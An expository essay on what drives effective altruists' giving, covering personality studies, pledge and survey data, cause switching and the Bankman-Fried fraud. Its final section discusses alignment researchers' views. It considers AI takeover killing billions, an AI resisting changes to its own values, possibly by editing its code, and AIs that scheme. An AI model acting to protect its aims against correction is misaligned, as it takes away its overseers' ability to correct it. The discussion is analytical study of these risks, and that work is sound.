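| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Best | Worst | In between |
| Concern for people in trouble | Similar to ordinary people | Highest | – |
| Loyalty to family | Lowest | Similar to ordinary people | – |
| Willingness to harm a few to benefit many | Highest | Similar to ordinary people | – |

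The 15.6% figure is probably too high for effective altruists in general. The researchers recruited partly through an online channel for Giving What We Can, where many people will have taken the 10% Pledge, and everyone reported their own donations. Donations also varied so much that a few very generous people must account for a large part of the average. Still, the gap between 15.6% and 3.7% is so wide that some of it would surely remain in a better sample.

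Effective altruists enjoyed hard thinking more than ordinary people did and were better at two kinds of reasoning problem. They were no more concerned about people in trouble, and were worse at recognising emotions in written statements. Organ donors scored higher than both other groups on most measures of empathy. Within the groups, altruism did not divide so neatly between reasoning and feeling. Among effective altruists, those with more empathy were more willing to support effective charities, and those who scored higher on reasoning gave a smaller share of their income. Law and colleagues suggest that good reasoners may dwell more on what else they could do with the money.

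Effective altruists valued loyalty to family less than either of the other groups, and expressed less moral concern for their own friends and relatives. They were also almost a standard deviation more willing than ordinary people to accept harm to a few people for the benefit of many. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average effective altruist was more willing than about five in six members of the public. Law and colleagues point out that some may have been declaring allegiance to a philosophy, since nobody in the study had to harm anyone. But the movement's founding texts reject such harm, so its members seem to have gone further than those texts.

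### Why one comparison cannot show the cause

Law and colleagues tested effective altruists and organ donors only once, presumably years after many of them had joined the movement or given a kidney, and they say that their comparison cannot establish causes. Effective altruists may reason well because the movement attracts people who like puzzles, or because its members practise reasoning with one another. A university education might also encourage both reasoning and giving to distant strangers. The effective altruists were mostly men and the organ donors mostly women, which could explain some of the differences between those groups.

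Reasoning ability is also different from reflection. Someone can be excellent at puzzles and never ask whether distance matters morally. To show that reflection caused the altruism, researchers would have to know what these people believed and gave before they encountered the arguments, and what they would have done otherwise.

The organ donors show that people can make great sacrifices for strangers without belonging to a movement built on argument. They underwent surgery for someone they didn't know, and they gave away nearly three times as large a share of their income as ordinary people. When the researchers let them direct money to charities, they chose the effective ones more often than ordinary people did, yet they rated effectiveness in charity as less important. Some may have read Singer, since the researchers did not select donors by what they had read. But the donors did worse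 than the public on one test of reasoning and placed less importance on effectiveness, so they probably did not come to make these sacrifices mainly through arguments like Singer's.

Organ donors' concern for strangers also seems to have displaced less of their concern for people close to them. They cared about friends and family roughly as much as ordinary people did, and they cared more about loyalty to their own groups. Effective altruists may have lost some of their partiality by reasoning about it, or they may have had less to begin with, in which case they gave up little by accepting that strangers count as much as relatives.

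### Cause, guide or company

If argument caused the commitment, the same people would have given little without it. If it only guided them, they would have given generously anyway, perhaps to a hospice or a church, and they used the argument to choose where their money would do more good. If the community was the cause, people gave because they found friends who give a tenth of their income and think it normal, and they learned the reasons from those friends.

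Disposition and argument can both be necessary. Peanuts cause allergic reactions, but only in people who already have the allergy. Similarly, if only one student in eleven is open to Singer's argument, the argument could still cause all of that student's later giving. To show that argument only found people who already cared, a study would need evidence that members were unusually generous before they joined, not just unusual in some other way.

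The results of Law and colleagues count somewhat against the idea that the movement's arguments attracted people who already cared a great deal. Effective altruists did not report more concern for people in trouble than the public did, or attach more importance to caring for others and avoiding harm. They stood out for their impartiality and their enjoyment of hard thinking. Such people might well need an argument before they gave much, and might take it unusually seriously. But joining a movement that distrusts empathy could also have lowered their scores, and measurements from before they joined would help show whether it did.

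Argument had little effect in the experiments, which suggests that it mainly guides people who already care. A philosophy course changed a few lunch choices and a well-written page raised donations by about a dollar, so people who give away a sixth of their income may have had most of their motivation already. But many effective altruists have spent years with the arguments, while nobody in the experiments did, and some participants read only a page.

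The meat classes offer some of the best hints of how other people affect a student's response to an argument. At the end of each class, students could pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% did, but the share ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another, although all the students had read the same article. One teacher saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, after which others seemed to follow. Pledges were also more common when teachers said they were vegetarian (31%) than when they said they were not (20%). Even if the small size of the classes explains some of the gap between them, the argument's effect depended heavily on who else was in the room.

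Effective altruists who believed more strongly in impartial beneficence did not report giving a larger share of their income, which also fits this account. If conviction drove their giving, we might expect the most convinced to give the largest share. A shared norm of giving 10% would lead people to give similar shares however convinced they were. The evidence is weak because nearly everyone in the movement accepts the principle to some degree, so there is little variation to study.

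Wider research on social norms gives less support to the idea that company explains everything. In *Social Norms and Charitable Giving*, Chapman, Spence and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of whether people give more when they believe that others give or approve of giving. They found an effect only in published studies that had not been preregistered. Researchers who choose their analysis afterwards, and journals that prefer positive results, can make an effect look larger than it is. However, showing people a sentence about what other donors gave is a poor test of how ten years of having friends who give would affect them.

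The most plausible reading is that argument caused some people to give far more, but only a small minority who already found impartiality natural and liked to follow reasons where they led. The company of others probably helped turn agreement into regular donations. The claim about the minority has the best support, while the evidence for the effect of company is mostly anecdotes and a few classroom studies.

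### A study that would separate them

Researchers could begin with students who would like effective altruism but have never heard of it. If the New York figures hold elsewhere, a survey of 40,000 students would find about 3,500 who were extremely sympathetic, of whom about 3,000 did not know of the movement. The researchers would record what these 3,000 already gave, and to whom, and measure their empathy, reasoning and loyalty to family, then randomly assign them to four groups of about 750.

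One group would read and think through the arguments alone, with no contact with members. Another would have regular dinners with people who give a tenth of their income and talk about it as an ordinary habit, but don't explain why they give. A third group would do both, and a fourth would do neither. An equal number of less sympathetic students would be divided among the same four groups, to show how much depends on disposition. After ten years, the researchers would compare everyone's donations, using receipts instead of memory.

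If argument is a cause, the students who only read should end up giving more in total than those who got nothing, even among students who gave little at the start. If argument only redirects giving, they should give about as much as before, but to different charities. If the community is the cause, the dinners should work about as well without the arguments as with them, and the students who only read should drift back to their old habits, as the economics students did with meat. The effects of argument and community might also depend on each other. For instance, neither would be enough alone if 5% of the students who got both gave a tenth of their income (about 38 people), compared with 1% in each of the other three groups (about eight people each).

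The dinners would be the hardest part to run, because guests would ask their hosts why they give so much, and the hosts would have to avoid answering for ten years. An easier study would use a student group whose introductory course has more applicants than places, and admit people by lottery. That would show how the course affects people who are already interested enough to apply, but it could not separate the effect of the reading from the effect of the friends they make there.

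## How far did the commitment go, and did it last?

The evidence on how far effective altruists change their lives comes from an annual survey, Giving What We Can's records, and a few people who tried to find out what had become of their friends, because nobody has run a ten-year study of the question. Most people in the movement give modestly, and a small minority give a great deal. Many who promise to give for life stop reporting gifts within a few years.

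### The median giver and the mean

The research organisation Rethink Priorities, which runs the annual survey, last asked in 2020 how much people donate, so the newest figures for the whole movement cover gifts made in 2019. According to Rethink Priorities' *Donations*, the median respondent gave 2.14% of their income. The mean was between 9.4% and 12.5%, depending on how the researchers treated people with very low or missing incomes. About a fifth gave 10% or more.

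A few large donors are enough to produce that gap. If ten people each earn $50,000, and eight give $1,000, one gives $5,000 and one gives $30,000, the median donation is 2% of income and the mean is 8.6%. In the real survey, 1.3% of donors gave 60% of the $10.7 million that respondents reported. The mean is the right figure for working out how much money the movement raises, but it is a poor guide to what a typical member gives.

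Rethink Priorities notes that people who take the survey tend to give a substantially larger share of their income than the US public does. The survey's median looks close to the 2% of gross domestic product that Americans give to charity, but that national figure is a kind of mean, and very rich donors supply much of it.

Youth explains only part of the low median. Among people with full-time jobs who earned more than $10,000 and weren't students, the median was 2.92%, and 24% gave a tenth or more. The sample could also make the median too high or too low. Almost a third of respondents skipped the donation question, and if they did so because they had given little, the true median is lower. But the survey also includes many people who had only just discovered the movement, and leaving out those who joined in 2020 raises the median gift from $528 to $761. The 15.6% average that Law and colleagues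 found describes committed members better than typical ones.

Small changes from year to year mean little, because estimates for a single year can also differ. Rethink Priorities first reported a median of 3.23% of income for gifts made in 2018, but later reported 2.61%.

### Pledges, jobs and a few extreme cases

People who take the 10% Pledge promise much more than the median respondent gives. About 1,100 people took it in 2025, according to Giving What We Can (2026). Besides its lifetime pledgers, Giving What We Can lists 1,819 people on trial pledges, who have promised at least 1% of their income for a fixed period. In the 2018 survey, Rethink Priorities found that the median person who had taken the 10% Pledge gave 7.22% of their income. Some of them were students or had only just pledged, so broken promises don't explain all of the shortfall.

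A few people go much further. Those who take the Further Pledge choose an amount to live on and give away everything they earn above it. Scott Alexander, the blogger who described the drowning child thought experiment as the movement's core, gave one of his kidneys to a stranger.

Others choose a well-paid job so that they can donate more, which effective altruists call earning to give. In 2017, 38% of the survey's non-students said they were doing this, compared with 23% in 2020, though the wording of the question had changed. The label is a poor guide to how much someone gives. In the 2020 survey, the median person earning to give had donated $2,000, or 4.58% of their income, and only about 30% had given a tenth. Among those who had joined the movement by 2014, the median was about 20% of income and around $20,000. These early joiners may have become more generous as their salaries rose,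 or they may have been more committed from the start. The less committed ones may also have left by 2020 and stopped answering surveys.

Donation figures don't include the income some people give up by changing jobs. If a lawyer leaves a firm that pays her $150,000 for a charity that pays $70,000, her income falls by more than half, but if she donates 2% of her new salary, she looks like the median respondent. In 2020, about 8% of respondents who named a career path worked for non-profits within the movement. Some of them will have taken a large pay cut, but for others it will have been the best job they were likely to get.

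Career changes on the scale that 80,000 Hours most hopes for are rarer. Benjamin Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, estimated that only around 300 longtermists had the ability and dedication that such changes typically require. He ran 80,000 Hours at the time, so he was well placed to know these people, but he was also judging his own organisation's success.

### Who stays

Joey Savoie, who had worked for several of the movement's charities, made one of the first attempts to measure how many people leave. In *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), he listed 38 people he had met in his first year and had stayed in touch with. He sorted them by dedication, not donations, into a "50%" group of 16, for whom effective altruism came first in most big decisions, and a "10%" group of 22, for whom it was one consideration among others. Five years later, nine of the 16 and eight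 of the 22 were still at about the same level. He did not count changing causes as drifting.

Most of those who left the top group had moved down to the "10%" group, and only about two of the 16 had given up altogether, so the common summary that half of effective altruists drop out within five years is an overstatement. The sample was also tiny and made up of Savoie's friends. He thought this probably made the figures too optimistic, because he tended to befriend dedicated people and lose touch with those who left.

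Todd collected several other estimates and came away more hopeful. The table combines some of them with Savoie's figures.

| Group | People | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's "50%" group | 16 | 5 | 44% less involved, including about 13% who left |
| Savoie's "10%" group | 22 | 5 | 64% less involved or left |
| Early team at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 | 18% left, another 12% less involved |
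| Everyone at a 2014 weekend retreat | 69 | 6 | 14% left |
| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 6 | 4% left |
| People who took the 2014 survey | About 1,500 | 4 | 40% apparently left |

The last estimate is the roughest. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, but in the 2018 survey only 885 respondents said they had joined the movement by 2014. Some of the missing people may have tired of filling in surveys rather than left.

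Todd guessed that about 10% of highly engaged people with close friends in the movement would become less involved over five years, compared with 40% of people who had taken the 10% Pledge but had little other contact with the movement. Todd expected friendships and a sense of identity to matter more than how dedicated people said they were. Twenty of the 24 speakers at the retreat had jobs in the movement six years later, and leaving it would have meant finding new work and perhaps new friends. People with those jobs may also have been the most committed to begin with, so their staying does not show that the jobs kept them.

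Savoie's friends gave many reasons for drifting, but for many of them a large life change played a part, such as starting work, moving to a new city, marrying or having children. Most had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. A man who stops donating when his twins are born may still believe every premise of the pond argument but lack the money and time to act on it. One commenter on Savoie's post therefore objected to calling this a change in values. After she had a baby, people in the movement kept assuming that she no longer cared about doing good. She thought such assumptions could themselves push parents out, because people often hear about jobs and projects by word of mouth.

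Todd wrote before the movement's largest scandal, and warned that past dropout rates might look too low because there had not yet been a major scandal.

### Not reporting and not giving

Giving What We Can has far more data than Savoie or Todd, but its records show who reports donations, which is not quite the same as who gives. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fitted a curve to the records of people who had pledged between 2013 and 2023. The share who record any gift in a given year is roughly

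*P*(*t*) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^*t*

where *t* is the number of years since the pledge. In the first year, when *t* is 0, 59% record a gift. The part above the floor of 27.8% then shrinks by 48% a year, so the share falls to 44% in the second year, 36% in the third and about 29% after five years. People who keep recording gifts give about $8,500 a year on average, and in recent groups that amount has stayed fairly steady. The decline therefore comes from people who disappear from the records entirely, more than from everyone giving a little less.

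The pledge does not require anyone to report their donations, and several members have said online that they have given for years without doing so. To find out how common this is, Whitfield surveyed people with no recorded gifts in 2023. About one in ten answered, and 28 of those 48 people had given to highly effective charities. But people who have kept a promise are more likely to answer a question about it, so Whitfield's team followed up with 50 of those who had not responded. Six replied with a figure, and all six had given nothing to such charities. Two others said they had donated but did not say how much.

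These answers leave a wide range for the share of pledgers who gave. About 65% of the people who had pledged before 2023 recorded no gift that year. If 28 out of every 48 of them gave anyway, about 73% of all pledgers gave something. If almost none of those who ignored the survey gave, as the follow-up suggests, the share is only about 40%. Whitfield thinks the true share is closer to 40%, which is reasonable because people who gave tend to be more willing to answer such questions. Both figures count a pledger who gave $50 as a donor but exclude one who gave a tenth of her income to her local hospice.

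Someone who gave nothing in 2023 may not have abandoned the pledge. Most of those who answered the follow-up said that they intended to give later or had no income that year, and a pledge to give a tenth of income requires nothing from someone who has none. Replying to a reader in *GWWC's 2023–2024 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (2025), Whitfield says that the organisation has no reliable estimate of how many people fulfil the pledge.

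The next evaluation, *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, June 2026), found that people drop out even faster than this, but that those who stay give more as the years pass. The two changes roughly cancel out, and the average new pledger is still likely to give about $100,000 over a lifetime. People who move up to the 10% Pledge from a trial pledge stay much longer than other pledgers. The trial may have helped them form a habit, or it may have screened out people who would have dropped out anyway.

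For the earlier evaluation, Whitfield also asked pledgers what they would have given if they had never heard of Giving What We Can, and estimated from their answers that about a third of pledge donations happened because of the organisation. Pledgers can hardly know what they would have done otherwise, but if their answers are even roughly right, most of the money would have gone to charity without the pledge, and average giving across all pledgers greatly overstates how much it changed them.

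### From malaria nets to the long-term future

Many people who stayed in the movement changed what they cared about most. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they started with. Of those who switched, 57% left global poverty, and a little over half chose the long-term future when they could pick only one broad cause.

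Many people first come to the movement through malaria nets and the pond argument, so we would expect most switchers to have started with global poverty. The 57% figure therefore doesn't show that people find it easier to abandon than other causes. The causes respondents ended up with are more informative. About 41% of all respondents chose the long-term future, and 55% of that group had switched causes at some point. So roughly 22% of all respondents had come to the long-term future from another cause, and about 18% had favoured it from the start. Among those who chose global poverty, 84% had never switched.

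For the 22%, this looks like displacement, but respondents' donations had shifted much less than their opinions. In the following year's survey, only about a fifth of respondents said where any of their donations had gone. Those who did reported giving $1.7 million to global poverty charities and $418,000 to charities working on AI and the long-term future. Longtermists may do more of their good through their jobs, which these figures leave out.

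By 2024, AI risk had drawn level with global health and poverty as the survey's highest-rated cause. When respondents divided up the movement's resources, they gave on average about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to helping animals in the near term. These averages combine clearly different answers from respondents who said they were highly engaged with the movement and those who said they were less engaged.

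| Share of resources | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| People in the near term | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Selection alone could make longer-standing members more longtermist as a group, even if thinking about these questions for longer had no effect on their views. Suppose 100 people join, 50 who favour malaria nets and 50 who favour AI safety. The movement has more jobs and conferences for the second group, so after five years 40 of them remain, compared with 25 of the first group. The share who favour AI safety has risen from 50% to 62% without anyone changing their mind. Someone who favours malaria nets also has less reason to be engaged, since she can donate to GiveWell's charities every December and never attend a meeting.

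The 2019 survey avoids part of this problem because people reported their own changes of mind, although it missed those who had left. It also gives some reason to think that people's priorities depend partly on the company they keep. Members of LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI, were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to choose the long-term future, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. People who had joined through Singer's organisation, The Life You Can Save, were 16 points more likely to choose global poverty. If reflection alone determined people's priorities, those who joined through different groups should reach similar conclusions. They might still do so with more time, and Rethink Priorities warns against reading too much into these links because its models explained at most about 15% of the variation in people's choices.

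Some respondents who give money to longtermist causes may not be longtermists. The 2024 question included global catastrophic risks in that category, so people who fear AI mainly because it threatens people alive today would probably have put their money there too. When asked directly whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, respondents were neutral on average, but there were clusters of people who agreed and clusters who disagreed.

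On average, they also neither favored nor opposed being "roughly risk-neutral" even if that made them more likely to have no impact at all, and most people's answers fell near the middle. They were somewhat more comfortable supporting long shots that would do a lot of good if they succeeded. These questions cover the risk of wasting one's own efforts, but not risking other people's money, which is where the movement's best-known risk-taker went wrong.

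### Bankman-Fried's bets

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student and already a utilitarian when MacAskill met him and suggested earning to give. He became a trader, founded the trading firm Alameda Research and then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and said he would give away nearly everything he made. In 2022 he told 80,000 Hours that a donor should take bigger risks than other rich people, because a second billion dollars adds little to one person's comfort but can help almost as many people as the first.

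That March, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, as long as the new Earth really was an addition, and would keep playing double or nothing. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by 22%, but the chance that anything is left after them is about one in 840. The formal debate about fanaticism involves tiny probabilities, whereas each of these bets is close to even, but a person who never stops accepting them will almost certainly lose everything.

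FTX collapsed in November 2022 because Alameda had been secretly spending FTX customers' deposits. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts. Judge Lewis Kaplan put the customers' losses at $8 billion and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan denied him a new trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 12 June, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's case summary, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week.

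People who blame his ideas can point to the trial testimony of Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend. She said he thought the usual utilitarian defences of rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not work, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. She also said he would be happy to flip a coin that might destroy the world, if winning would make the world more than twice as good. Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, but she is unlikely to have invented the coin flip, because he had told Cowen something very similar in public.

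Others think Bankman-Fried would have done something similar whatever he believed. Days after FTX collapsed, he told a Vox reporter, in messages he later said he had not meant to be public, that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. If that was true, he never had an overriding commitment for reflection to produce. MacAskill argued in 2024 that the fraud did not look like a careful calculation, and that executives who commit such crimes seldom weigh the consequences at all. MacAskill had encouraged Bankman-Fried and has an interest in clearing the ideas they shared. Still, a utilitarian who had calculated carefully would have seen that stealing from a million customers was likely to harm the causes he supported.

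The business gave him unusual opportunities. John Ray, who took over FTX after the collapse and had earlier managed what was left of Enron, told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. Alameda could run a huge negative balance on the exchange without triggering the safeguards that applied to other traders. When crypto prices fell in 2022 and lenders wanted their money back, he had access to the customers' deposits. The founders of Celsius and Terraform, two other crypto companies that failed that year, have also pleaded guilty to fraud, and neither man was known as an effective altruist.

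In 2018 a large group of Alameda's staff walked out, partly because they were worried about Bankman-Fried's risk management and business ethics. Many of them were effective altruists who had read much the same books as he had, so it is hard to blame the ideas alone. But other people's restraint doesn't show that the ideas were harmless to him. The belief that a good cause justifies bigger bets may be especially dangerous in a man who likes gambling and has access to billions of dollars. It seems most likely that the weak controls made the theft possible, his character made him willing, and his beliefs gave him a reason never to stop. One case cannot show whether he would have stopped without those beliefs.

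### Brakes on maximising

Two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky published a warning that maximising is perilous. He argued that anyone who tries to get as much as possible of one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, which is a terrible plan unless they are sure they have picked the right thing. He pointed out that effective altruists are deeply unsure what "good" is and how to measure it. He thought the movement mostly avoided disaster because its members are reasonable people with mixed values, who keep their promises and look after their friends without asking whether it is optimal.

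If Karnofsky is right, the restraint comes largely from ordinary decency that people had before they encountered the arguments, and it is weakest in those who take the arguments most literally. Tyler Alterman lost that restraint when he stopped calling his mother, though he harmed mainly himself. On this view, the survey's low median need not reflect badly on people who give 2% and keep up their hobbies, since they may never have intended to maximise anything.

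Another limit on the commitment is a side constraint, a rule about what a person may do even for a good end. An accountant with a side constraint against stealing will not take $5,500 from a client to save a child from malaria, even if she is sure she won't get caught. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism allows such rules, and Greaves and MacAskill claim a duty to help the far future only when doing so breaks no serious moral rule. After FTX collapsed, MacAskill said that the movement had stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits for years, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had not listened.

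How well this restraint works depends on why someone accepts it. Many utilitarians follow the rule against stealing because people who think they have found a profitable exception are usually wrong, and because a movement that tolerates theft will lose everyone's trust. These reasons are sensible, but they rest on estimates of consequences, so a large enough expected benefit can outweigh them. According to Ellison, Bankman-Fried had considered this kind of defence and rejected it. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong in itself doesn't have to weigh the consequences, but she must sometimes refuse to do what she believes would produce the most good. That is difficult to reconcile with the reasoning that took her from rescuing a child in a pond to helping people in Bengal.

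A third approach limits how much a funder spends on the basis of any one set of beliefs. Karnofsky called it worldview diversification when he set it out in 2016 for the funder that is now Coefficient Giving. Suppose a foundation has $900 million and thinks there is an even chance that future people count as much as living ones. If it multiplies the possible trillions of future lives by that chance, they still outweigh everything else, and malaria nets get nothing. Under worldview diversification, it might instead give $300 million each to the long-term future, global health and farm animals, and look for the best use of each share.

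Karnofsky had several reasons for splitting the money. The best opportunities in any one field run out, so the last $100 million for AI safety may achieve much less than the first. A foundation that works in several fields also learns about each of them, and can move its money if it changes its mind. And if people with different views had to agree on a split before they knew which view would have the larger stakes, they might well choose one that left each with something. The first reason works even for a strict maximiser, but only once the leading cause has begun to run short of good projects. The last gives the nets a protected share even while the calculation favours spending everything elsewhere.

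This keeps the original objects of concern from being displaced completely. If Daniel had set aside a fixed share for animals, some of it might still have gone to the oiled birds, though probably more would have gone to hens. But the method doesn't determine how large each share should be. The 2024 respondents' near-even split doesn't determine it either, because the average would be the same whether everyone wanted equal shares or a third of people gave everything to each of the three causes. In fact, only a few respondents gave everything to a single cause. Most divided the resources, including many who thought one cause deserved more than the others.

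## Would an AI's slight care for people grow in the same way?

The effective altruists who changed their lives most seem to have already cared somewhat about strangers or animals when they encountered the arguments. They also seem to have wanted to be consistent and impartial, and to have been ready to treat the limits of their feelings as an error. Nothing else they wanted was strong enough to stop them, and many found friends who admired the changes they made. The evidence is better for some of these conditions than for others, and people may not need them all. An AI trained on human writing might meet some of them but not others.

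### How much care is there to start with?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an AI could well have at least a little real concern for people. He said so in an online reply to Nate Soares, who invented the story of Daniel and the oiled birds. Christiano measures kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want, and he puts humanity's share at well over a millionth. American charity fits that estimate, since advocacy against factory farming gets about four millionths of gross domestic product and pet shelters get about 200 millionths. But Americans also run factory farms, so this much kindness does not stop people from treating animals very badly when it is useful to them.

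As Christiano reads them, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another researcher who expects AI to be indifferent to us, put about a 90% chance on an AI's kindness being below a trillionth. He finds that confidence odd because humans, our one example of smart minds, are a million times kinder than that. Evolution wasn't trying to make us kind to weaker species, while developers train AIs to imitate and please people, which seems at least as likely to produce some kindness. Even so, Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%.

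Yudkowsky answers that human kindness depended on many accidents, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of using empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that if ten separate accidents each made us a little kinder, another process will probably have accidents of its own. He does accept that evolution mostly shaped us while we were still fairly stupid, whereas developers go on training an AI as it gets smarter. If they train it long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap, it will stop being kind.

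Current language models are generous in simple games, though how generous depends on their instructions. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. According to *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), one model gave away 49.1% on average when told to play a generous person and 22.1% when told to play a selfish one. People give about 28%. Even the selfish version gave far more than a millionth of the money, but a language model doesn't need money, so it loses nothing by giving it away in a game.

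### A weight of one in a thousand

Suppose an AI gives people a weight of 0.001 and everything else it values a weight of 0.999. How much it spends on people then depends on how fast the value of extra spending falls.

If value is logarithmic, each doubling of the spending on an aim adds the same amount of value. With a share *x* of its resources going to people, the AI maximises

0.001 × ln(*x*) + 0.999 × ln(1 − *x*)

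and the best *x* is 0.001, so people get 0.1%. If value is linear, the last unit is worth as much as the first, and the AI maximises

0.001 × *b* × *x* + 0.999 × (1 − *x*)

where *b* is how much good a unit of resources does for people, compared with what the AI first believed. At the start *b* is 1, and people get nothing because every unit does 999 times as much good elsewhere. Reflection can raise *b*, much as Daniel's concern grew when he went from one bird to about 16,700. The AI's spending does not change when *b* reaches 10 or 500, but once *b* passes 999, people get everything.

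In the logarithmic case, people's share stays at 0.1% even after the AI learns that it could help 1,000 times as many of them. This is because the logarithm of *bx* is ln(*b*) + ln(*x*), and ln(*b*) is the same whatever the AI spends. To raise that share, reflection would have to change the weight itself. The table adds a case in between, where value grows with the square root of the benefit.

| How value grows | People's share at the start | Benefit 1,000 times larger | Benefit a million times larger |
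|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Square root | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Linear | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A thousandfold increase is small by longtermist standards, since counting future people on Earth multiplies the number of people at stake by about 12,000. But the AI's other aims might grow too. If it wants to build computers and learns that the galaxy has room for 12,000 times as many computers as it had assumed, people are no better off.

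Most people's giving looks roughly logarithmic. In the experiment by Vieira and colleagues, donors gave about the same to a programme that barely worked as to a highly effective one. Effective altruists still divide their income in a logarithmic way, but the way they allocate their donations is closer to linear. Someone who takes the 10% Pledge gives a tenth whether a child's life costs $800 or $5,500 to save, and keeps the rest for rent and holidays. But the whole tenth may go to whatever does the most good, which is why Daniel's birds got nothing. Only a few people, such as those who live on a fixed sum and give away the rest, come close to the linear pattern with their whole income.

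People have diminishing returns partly because they have bodies and limited time. Once they have eaten enough, for example, they don't want more food. An AI that wants more computers may never have enough of them, in which case it could care about people exactly as much as we care about cows and spend nothing on them. The millionth that Christiano sees in human behaviour comes from people, whose wants are limited in ways that the AI's may not be.

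Steven Byrnes, who works on how to align a hypothetical AI modelled on the human brain, meets a similar problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He considers giving such an AI a drive that makes other people's pleasure rewarding to it. The AI might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips if the drive is too strong, while an extremely weak drive would do nothing. Byrnes hopes that some strength in between would make the drive important without crushing everything else, though he doesn't know which. The linear model has no such strength, because the AI jumps from spending nothing on people to spending everything. His hope therefore depends on the AI having diminishing returns, or some other motive that limits what it will do for the sake of people's pleasure.

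### Would an AI want to be consistent?

A man who gives to dogs but ignores hens will never start on the argument if he doesn't mind the inconsistency. Some people who study AI expect a learning system to try to resolve such inconsistencies. They think training leaves an AI with many partial values, each of which worked in some situations. When the AI faces a choice that none of them covers, such as where to give money, it looks for a new principle and checks it against the values it already has. If the principle conflicts with them, the AI amends or drops it. Ruth does much the same when she weighs Singer's principle against her certainty that she may buy a coat.

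Others doubt that this happens by default. An AI in a new situation may act on what its old values imply, even if the result looks absurd to us, and never notice a problem. Its starting values also limit where reflection can lead. An AI that cared only about paperclips could reflect for a century on what makes a paperclip ideal and come no closer to caring about people.

An AI may even have a reason to avoid reflection. Byrnes points out that anyone with plans for the distant future will usually resist changes to what they want. For example, a man campaigning for nuclear disarmament would turn down a meditation workshop that promised to leave him at peace with the world as it is. An AI could protect its aims more thoroughly than he can, because it might be able to edit its own code. Byrnes thinks the tendency to resist such changes is very strong but not inevitable, since many people are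 glad their values have changed with age.

Developers could also train an AI to reflect. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that we should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that sometimes change their priorities because of moral arguments. Present-day morality probably contains serious errors, and an AI that simply preserved it would keep them. The blogger would first want strong evidence that the AIs weren't scheming. Their desires would also have to change only for good reasons, and they would need a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company.

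An AI that really follows arguments might be persuaded to care less about people, though, and Bentham's Bulldog relies on the AI being more likely than we are to get the answers right. Byrnes finds it hard to accept either locking in a value, such as the badness of torture, or leaving it open. Developers who leave it open can't say what the AI will want after it has learned and thought much more. Locking it in rules out moral growth and may leave the AI with values that break down as the world changes.

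Early language models at least sounded impartial. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 of them how strongly they agreed with various moral statements, for example that it is wrong to keep money you don't need when it could help others a great deal. On a scale from 1 to 7, the public averages 3.65. Ten of the models scored significantly higher, and one reached 6.14. But larger models scored closer to the public average, and two of the more capable ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, scored below it. If better reasoning led models towards impartial beneficence, we would expect more capable models to score higher.

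Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a broader questionnaire and found that more capable models' moral judgements differ more from the public's and from one another's. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different questions and models. Neither suggests that more capable models are all arriving at effective altruists' view.

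### What would an AI have to correct?

Daniel used his strong feeling about one bird to correct his weak feeling about thousands. An AI may have no such gap. If it cares very slightly, and equally, about each of the eight billion people alive, it is already impartial. It can agree that a stranger in Lahore matters as much as one in Leeds and still value both at almost nothing. The pond argument works on people because they would wade in to save a child in front of them.

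The AI could still multiply its concern for one person by eight billion. It should handle large numbers better than we do, since it can do the multiplication without picturing anyone. But whether it acts on the result depends on how its values are structured, as in the weight model.

An AI trained as an assistant might care unequally about people after all. Companies reward it for helping the person it is talking to, so it could come to care a good deal about its users and hardly at all about anybody else. It might then ask, as in the pond argument, why a woman with a subscription should count for more than her neighbour without one. But it could remove the difference by caring less about the subscriber, unless it also wished to be more caring, as many people do. Training on helpful conversations may not produce that wish.

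### Rival aims

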